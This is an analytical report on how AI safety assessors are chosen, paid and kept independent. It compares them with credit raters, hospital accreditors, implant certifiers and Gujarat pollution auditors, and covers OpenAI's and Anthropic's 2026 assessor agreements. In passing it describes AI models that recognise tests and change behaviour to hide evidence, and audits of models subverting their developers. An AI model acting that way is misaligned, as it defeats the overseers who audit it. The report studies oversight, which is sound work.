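- French courts went back and forth. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021.

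The German claimant had argued that PIP's invoices would have shown that it was not buying enough of the approved gel. Her argument exposes a difficulty in the European court's test, which requires a certifier to investigate only when there are warning signs. A certifier that checks few records will miss most of those signs. An insurer that relies on an AI safety assessor can avoid this problem by specifying minimum checks in the contract, such as comparing a developer's account of its safeguards with its logs.

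The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and has tightened the requirements for becoming a notified body. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to get new certificates, partly because too few notified bodies had qualified in time to handle the work.

### When public bodies do the auditing

In the hospital and implant cases, public inspectors found what private assessors had missed. Both cases became well known because the private assessor failed, so they do not show that public bodies are better at auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines more systematically who does the auditing, but not how well they do it.

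One paper compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

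They then scored each industry on what they call criticality, which combines the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the industry. Government inspectors are heavily involved in aviation and in nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms do most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where the number of audits would overwhelm a public body.

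Some of the scores are doubtful. Stein and colleagues based possible harm on the most relevant event in the UK's National Risk Register. For finance, they used a technical failure at a large retail bank and scored the harm as low, although the regime covers credit ratings, whose failure contributed to a global crisis. They also scored information about radio devices as highly sensitive in an appendix, but said in the main text that private firms can audit these devices partly because the information is less sensitive. With only nine cases, changing a few scores could weaken the pattern.

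The study also does not show that the pattern is good. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the audits were or establish what caused the differences. They assume that a regime works better when its auditor suits the industry's risks.

On that assumption, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internals or to secret information. Under public supervision, private assessors could run standard benchmarks and audit companies' governance and most of their security. From the other industries, they estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of public staff. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, has about 29 people on comparable work for every $1 billion of industry revenue. At that ratio, the US AI industry would need about 720 people, based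 on the study's revenue figure of $25 billion. They call such estimates rough, since revenue is a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs.

### Six arrangements side by side

The table also covers proxy advice, financial audit and AI safety assessment. It describes the usual arrangement in the US, except for product certification, where it covers medical devices in the EU.

| | Credit ratings | Hospital accreditation | Product certification | Proxy advice | Financial audit | AI safety assessment |
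|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Issuer | Hospital | Manufacturer | Investors | Audited company | Developer, donors or government |
| Who appoints | Issuer | Hospital | Manufacturer | Investors | Board's audit committee | Usually the developer; raters choose whom to rate |
| Number of assessors | Ten recognised in 2024, three dominant | Several, one dominant | Dozens | Two dominant | Four for most large companies | About six leading ones, often one per specialty |
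| Automatic reliance | Common, but less so in bank rules since 2010 | Yes, for Medicare payment | Yes, for permission to sell | By some funds' choice | Yes, for legally required accounts | Rare so far |
| Liability | Occasional rulings and large settlements | Rare | Courts disagree | Rare | Well established | Largely untested |
| How soon errors show | Often years, at default | Within 60 days in a re-inspected sample | About a decade at PIP | Factual errors quickly; bad judgement rarely | Often years, when accounts are corrected | By chance; three months for Irregular's fault |
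| Ease of replacement | Hard while rules and contracts name the agencies | Moderate; state inspection is available | Slow; certifiers are short of capacity | Fairly easy | Possible within months, as after Andersen | Hard; four to five months at best |

Investors pay for proxy advice, yet advisers still gained great influence over how companies set pay. Changing who pays a rater therefore may not reduce dependence on it, although it removes one reason for the rater to please the companies it rates.

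How quickly errors come to light seems to depend more on whether anyone repeats the assessor's work than on how many assessors there are. Dozens of certifiers competed for manufacturers' business while PIP hid the unapproved silicone in its breast implants. The Joint Commission had almost no competition, but state inspectors found problems it had missed because Medicare sent them to the same hospitals.

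### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that AI safety assessors have no record of clear outcomes against which to test their assessments. A bond either defaults or does not, so anyone can later count how many bonds with each rating defaulted and check whether the ratings meant what the agency claimed.

Suppose an assessor's "low risk" verdict is supposed to mean a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, but the true chance is 3%. If a rating agency made this mistake with 1,000 similar borrowers, there would be about 300 defaults over ten years instead of 100, and people would notice even though defaults tend to cluster in recessions. For the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the expected number of accidents over ten years would be 2.7 instead of 0.9. Exactly one accident would be only about twice as likely with a 1% annual risk as with a 3% risk,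 which is far too little evidence to settle whether the verdicts were right.

People would also have to agree on what counts as an AI failure, whereas lenders define default in a contract. Google did not count Gemini's break-ins as misalignment, and two people recording AI failures could reasonably have classified them differently.

Even in finance, a default record is of limited use for judging new kinds of debt. The agencies had tracked corporate bonds for most of a century, but they could learn little from that about repackaged mortgages and nothing about CPDOs, which were new. AI models are closer to CPDOs than to corporate bonds because developers replace them within months, and an assessor's success with one model may not carry over to a successor with new abilities.

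Credit markets also have a measure of risk separate from ratings, which AI lacks. The price of insuring a bond against default changes as investors learn about the issuer, and a study that Partnoy co-wrote found that these prices reflected new information significantly faster than ratings did. Premiums for AI insurance might one day provide a similar measure, but not if insurers base them on METR's reports.

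AI auditing also differs from product certification in who can hide evidence from an inspector. PIP's staff had to move the silicone to hide it, and any of them could have told the regulator. An AI model that recognised a test and changed its behaviour would hide the evidence itself, possibly without anyone at the developer knowing.

Re-inspecting accredited hospitals is the practice most worth copying, because it finds hospitals that passed when they should have failed, without waiting for patient deaths to expose the error. It worked because Medicare paid the hospitals and could insist on a second inspection. Most AI developers still decide which outsiders to let in, so a regulator or large customer would need similar leverage to order one.

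## Choosing how many assessors to use and who appoints them

An insurer that wants a second opinion on an AI model has to decide how many assessors should examine it, whose verdict counts if they disagree, and who picks them.

### The case for one assessor

A single assessor asks every client the same questions, so if two systems receive different verdicts, the systems themselves probably differ. With several assessors, different verdicts may reflect only different methods, because the assessors have no common technical standards.

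Assessors also learn from experience what evidence to ask for. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but needed six days over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A less experienced team might have accepted the first set.

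A third advantage is that fewer people learn the developer's secrets. Reuters' sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded assessors could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch the assessors work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would remove part of a single assessor's first advantage, because nobody on its staff could compare two developers at first hand.

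The main arguments against using one assessor are the dangers described in earlier sections, which are shared errors, undetected false passes and the lack of a substitute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a broad pool of auditors encourages new methods. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would face more competition in a broader pool. Economists have also argued that a certifier without competitors may choose to reveal very little.

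### How little a monopoly certifier may reveal

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover the quality of sellers' products and decides what to tell buyers. He showed that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that products are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Sellers know what their own products are worth, but buyers do not. The certifier sets one fee and announces in advance what it will publish.

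If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $25. Sellers whose products are worth at least $50 pay it, and buyers work out that the remaining products are worth $25 on average. A seller with a $50 product therefore receives $25 whether it pays for a certificate ($50 − $25) or not. Half of the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

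Now suppose the certifier publishes only the names of the sellers that paid. If buyers assume that any unlisted product is worthless, every seller wants to be on the list. A listed product is then worth $50 on average, and the certifier can charge almost $50. It earns about four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. If some products were harmful, the certifier would also have to keep those off the list, which is why it sets the minimal standard.

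The result depends on strong assumptions. The certifier wants only profit, measures quality perfectly and keeps to its announced rule. Buyers understand the rule and assume the worst about any seller without a certificate. Sellers cannot change the quality of their products. Albano and Lizzeri dropped this last assumption in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* and found that a monopoly certifier does provide noisy information about quality, because no seller would pay to improve quality if buyers learned nothing about it.

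Lizzeri's model fits METR badly because METR takes no fee for its assessments and publishes detailed results. The model would better fit a commercial auditor whose certificate the law required every developer to have. That auditor could charge for the certificate while disclosing little beyond "pass", and customers would still avoid any developer without the certificate.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In its model, a monopolist sets a higher standard than the competitive market does and tests fewer products. Using more assessors may therefore not produce more information if developers choose among them. An insurer can protect itself by asking for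 scores, margins of error and a list of what the assessor could not examine, instead of accepting a pass alone.

### Rating shopping

Competition can also lower standards. Clients that pay their own assessors have reason to hire the most lenient one, and assessors have reason to be lenient to win the work. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive describing the problem to his board in 2007: "Ratings quality has surprisingly few friends." Issuers want high ratings, and investors dislike seeing bonds they already own downgraded.

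*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests whether competition made ratings worse. S&P and Moody's had long dominated the rating of American companies until Fitch became a serious third competitor. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn compare S&P's and Moody's ratings across industries as competition increased.

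Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default. These last two findings matter most, because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer.

The finding is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings differed for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

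The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did, even though DBRS, a smaller agency, seems to have been relatively lenient itself. The study also found that stricter regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

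These studies show that adding an assessor is not automatically an improvement, so the insurer should look at how developers choose among assessors before considering how many there are. The studies do not establish that a third AI safety assessor would lower the standards of the first two.

### Why the decision rule matters more than the number

In the earlier example, two assessors that each miss 10% of serious problems, with an error correlation of 0.5, both miss the same problem 5.5% of the time. That is the false-pass rate if the insurer requires both assessors to pass a system. If the client may use the better verdict, a dangerous system gets through when either assessor passes it, which happens 10% + 10% − 5.5% = 14.5% of the time. Compared with using one assessor, adding the second therefore lowers or raises the false-pass rate by 45%, depending on which rule applies.

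If a client can choose which assessor's verdict to use, adding assessors makes a dangerous system more likely to pass. For example, if five assessors each wrongly passed 10% of dangerous systems and their errors were independent, 41% of dangerous systems would get at least one pass (1 − 0.9⁵).

Requiring two passes also stops more safe systems. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a serious problem and each assessor wrongly fails 10% of the 80 safe ones, again with a correlation of 0.5. The table also includes a rule under which a third assessor, who is right nine times out of ten, settles every disagreement.

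| Rule | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Both must pass the system | 1.1 | 11.6 |
| Client may use the better verdict | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Third assessor settles disagreements | 1.3 | 5.1 |

Requiring passes from two assessors instead of one prevents 0.9 false passes and adds 3.6 false fails. Leaving aside the second assessor's fee, this is worthwhile if a false pass costs the insurer more than four times as much as a false fail. That seems likely for an AI agent that can make payments, but perhaps not for an internal scheduling tool.

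The third assessor would examine only nine of the 100 systems, and both kinds of error would be lower than with a single assessor. This may be too optimistic, since two good assessors are most likely to disagree about cases that are hard for anyone. The insurer could keep temporary restrictions on a disputed system until the third assessor reaches a verdict.

None of these rules works if the client can hide a verdict. The insurer should require the client to name every assessor it has approached and let each one report directly to the insurer. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to make it harder to shop for a favorable assessor, because developers currently negotiate a separate confidential contract with each assessor and sometimes do not disclose who the assessor is.

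### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experimental evidence on who should appoint assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits by private auditors they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

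They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
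- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also measured emissions at control plants and found that the old system was unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the experiment probably did not just attract more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

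The experiment does not show which change helped most, because no group of plants had random assignment without the central fee, or the central fee without repeat measurements. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect, but other things may also have changed. An insurer that copied only the random assignment could not expect the full 80% improvement.

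METR's experience suggests that an assessor may not be fully independent even when the client doesn't pay it. METR accepts no pay for assessing risks, yet it and Redwood acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They also said that OpenAI's feedback changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions.

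Another difference from Gujarat is that a second assessment of an AI model often produces another judgement, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days and get a number that everyone accepts. The closest substitute for remeasurement is to plant known faults and check whether the assessor finds them.

### Five ways to appoint assessors

**Rotation** requires the client to change assessor after a fixed period. EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. The United States requires only the lead partner to change. A new assessor has no past verdicts to defend, and each change gives someone a reason to re-examine old work. The strongest objection is that an assessor knows least about the client when it starts. Developers replace AI models within months, so an assessor might leave just as it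 had learned enough to be useful. Rotation is impossible where only one assessor covers a specialty.

In a joint audit, two assessors examine the client and sign one opinion. France has long required this for companies that publish group accounts. The assessors can challenge each other before the client sees a verdict. But if they divide the work to save time, only one of them checks each part, and each may assume the other was careful. Brundage and colleagues also warn that teams drawn from several organisations can make it unclear who is accountable. An insurer that wants two opinions should have each assessor record its own verdict before they discuss their findings.

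**Random assignment from a pool** removes the client's power to reward a lenient assessor with more work, and the Gujarat results support it when combined with other measures. The assessors in the pool must be able to replace one another. AI safety has about six leading assessors, mostly in different specialties, so a draw would often have only one qualified candidate. Somebody would also need the authority to make developers admit whoever was drawn. Insurers could try random assignment first with standard business systems, where several qualified assessors are easier to find.

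**A public assessor.** A government body does not need the client's business, and the law can give it a right to enter the client's premises. AISI has the first advantage but not the second, because it tests models under voluntary agreements. The main objection is that a public assessor would replace dependence on a single private assessor with dependence on a single public one. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could press its assessor to be lenient, and there would be no competing assessor to expose this. Governments also struggle to match the salaries developers offer.

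Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The nonprofit would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the accreditation of bad auditors, and it could order audits to be redone. A government would give final approval to its standards. To prevent any one government or industry from capturing the nonprofit, they propose varied funding, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing the board.

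The best argument against such a body is that its standards would make auditors' guidelines more alike. A mistake in those standards could then affect every auditor, much as programmers working from one specification made some of the same mistakes. Withdrawing accreditation is also a weak threat while there are so few auditors, as the KPMG case suggests. The body could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by specifying what an audit must establish and letting auditors choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues favour this approach, mainly because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

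These arrangements can be combined. For example, an oversight body could assign auditors from a pool it maintains and have a public assessor repeat a sample of their work. If the insurer can afford only one change, it should probably appoint and pay for a second assessor on a few important systems. That requires no new law, and the second assessor would depend on the insurer for its appointment instead of the developer.

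### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 show what happens when a developer chooses its own assessors and negotiates with each one. thezvi quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months. It will test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests bring such behaviour out, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.
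- METR sets its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring itself, depends on agreeing its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
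- Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called METR's remit "extremely narrow" but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. thezvi objects that none of the collaborations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones reports that the terms in Apollo's announcement let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article quotes the published terms.

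Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few auditors would be comfortable assessing a company that had recently considered buying them.

OpenAI replies that this is only a first phase, and that it developed the rules with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to keep working with several outside groups to build a "healthy assessment ecosystem". OpenAI also gave the assessors more access than many outside testers get, including to source code and training data where their work requires it.

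### Whether four assessors give four opinions

OpenAI's four assessors mostly answer different questions, so they do little to check one another's work. If each misses 10% of the serious faults in its own area, having four of them doesn't lower that rate. If each area has one serious fault, the chance that at least one is missed is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

The questions overlap a little. METR could find subversion that Apollo had missed in the training run. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests were poor, readers should have less confidence in any Apollo conclusion that relied on them. OpenAI may therefore get somewhat more than one opinion on subversion, but it gets only Transluce's on the quality of its alignment tests.

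Dividing the work lets assessors concentrate on what they do best, and together they cover more risks than four copies of one assessment would. OpenAI has worked this way for some time. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that the company arranged in several separate areas, including deception and offensive hacking.

Two assessors can also examine the same thing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a test in which AISI and Apollo both examined a model for misalignment before its release and looked at whether it could tell that it was being tested. OpenAI could do something similar by asking METR and Apollo to answer the same question about the large training run, using the same records and without seeing each other's answer. Comparing their answers would then be more informative than it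 is now, whether they agreed or disagreed.

### Anthropic's progress

In September, Dario Amodei called for assessors who could publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Anthropic did not offer this at first. Reuters' sources say that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some assessors had changed. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions. It says that assessors it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

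On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes them:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

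METR's six people can use Anthropic's computers, office space and internal tools, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can redact only information in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

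Anthropic has therefore come closer than OpenAI to what its chief executive promised, but METR is its only assessor at the top level. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. For now, anyone who wants a well-informed outside opinion on Anthropic's internal risks depends on METR. OpenAI has more assessors, but each sees less than METR does at Anthropic.

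Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but the comparison leaves out who appoints the examiners. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose or remove them. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from its client from 0 to 3, and reserve the top grade for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone else and have enforceable rights of access. METR meets the payment condition, but it works at Anthropic by invitation.

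### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI accused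 her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. The leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

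The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, though these may be confidential, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors.

The dismissals could still make assessments worse. Employees who have read about them may tell METR or Apollo less, whether or not OpenAI was justified, and neither assessor could tell what they had left out. The limits on what Apollo can publish from its talks with employees add to the problem.

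Assessors have asked for protection against this. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for safeguards against retaliation, and METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. An insurer could require written rules on what employees may tell an assessor, so that cautious employees know what they can share.

### What the laws and the Accord require

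The one-page White House Accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how assessors should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, so a developer can evidently claim to comply while choosing its assessors, their questions and some of the people on their teams. Reporting to a committee of the board gives an auditor some independence from the managers who decide on releases, but the board still answers to the company's shareholders.

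Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits of large developers, but it leaves the developers to commission them. The control plants in Gujarat also commissioned their own audits, although their auditors worked in a market where false reports were routine and rarely had consequences.

Two California measures, AB 1405 on a registry of auditors and SB 813 on verification organisations, deal with who may act as an assessor. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, with developers choosing among them. Any such system encourages developers to shop for favourable ratings unless the state compares the approved bodies' verdicts. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does not stop a developer from picking the most lenient one listed or keeping the same one for decades.

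California's earlier law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies mainly on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment. One of its writers works at Transluce, which would benefit from such a system, but there is a real shortage of assessors.

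Before relying on an audit under any of these laws, the insurer should find out who chose the auditor, who can dismiss it, how long it has served and whether the developer approached anyone else first. Where the law leaves those choices to the developer, the insurer can set stricter terms in its own contracts. For example, it could accept the developer's auditor for most systems but reserve the right to appoint a second one, at its own expense and without notice, for any system it considers critical.
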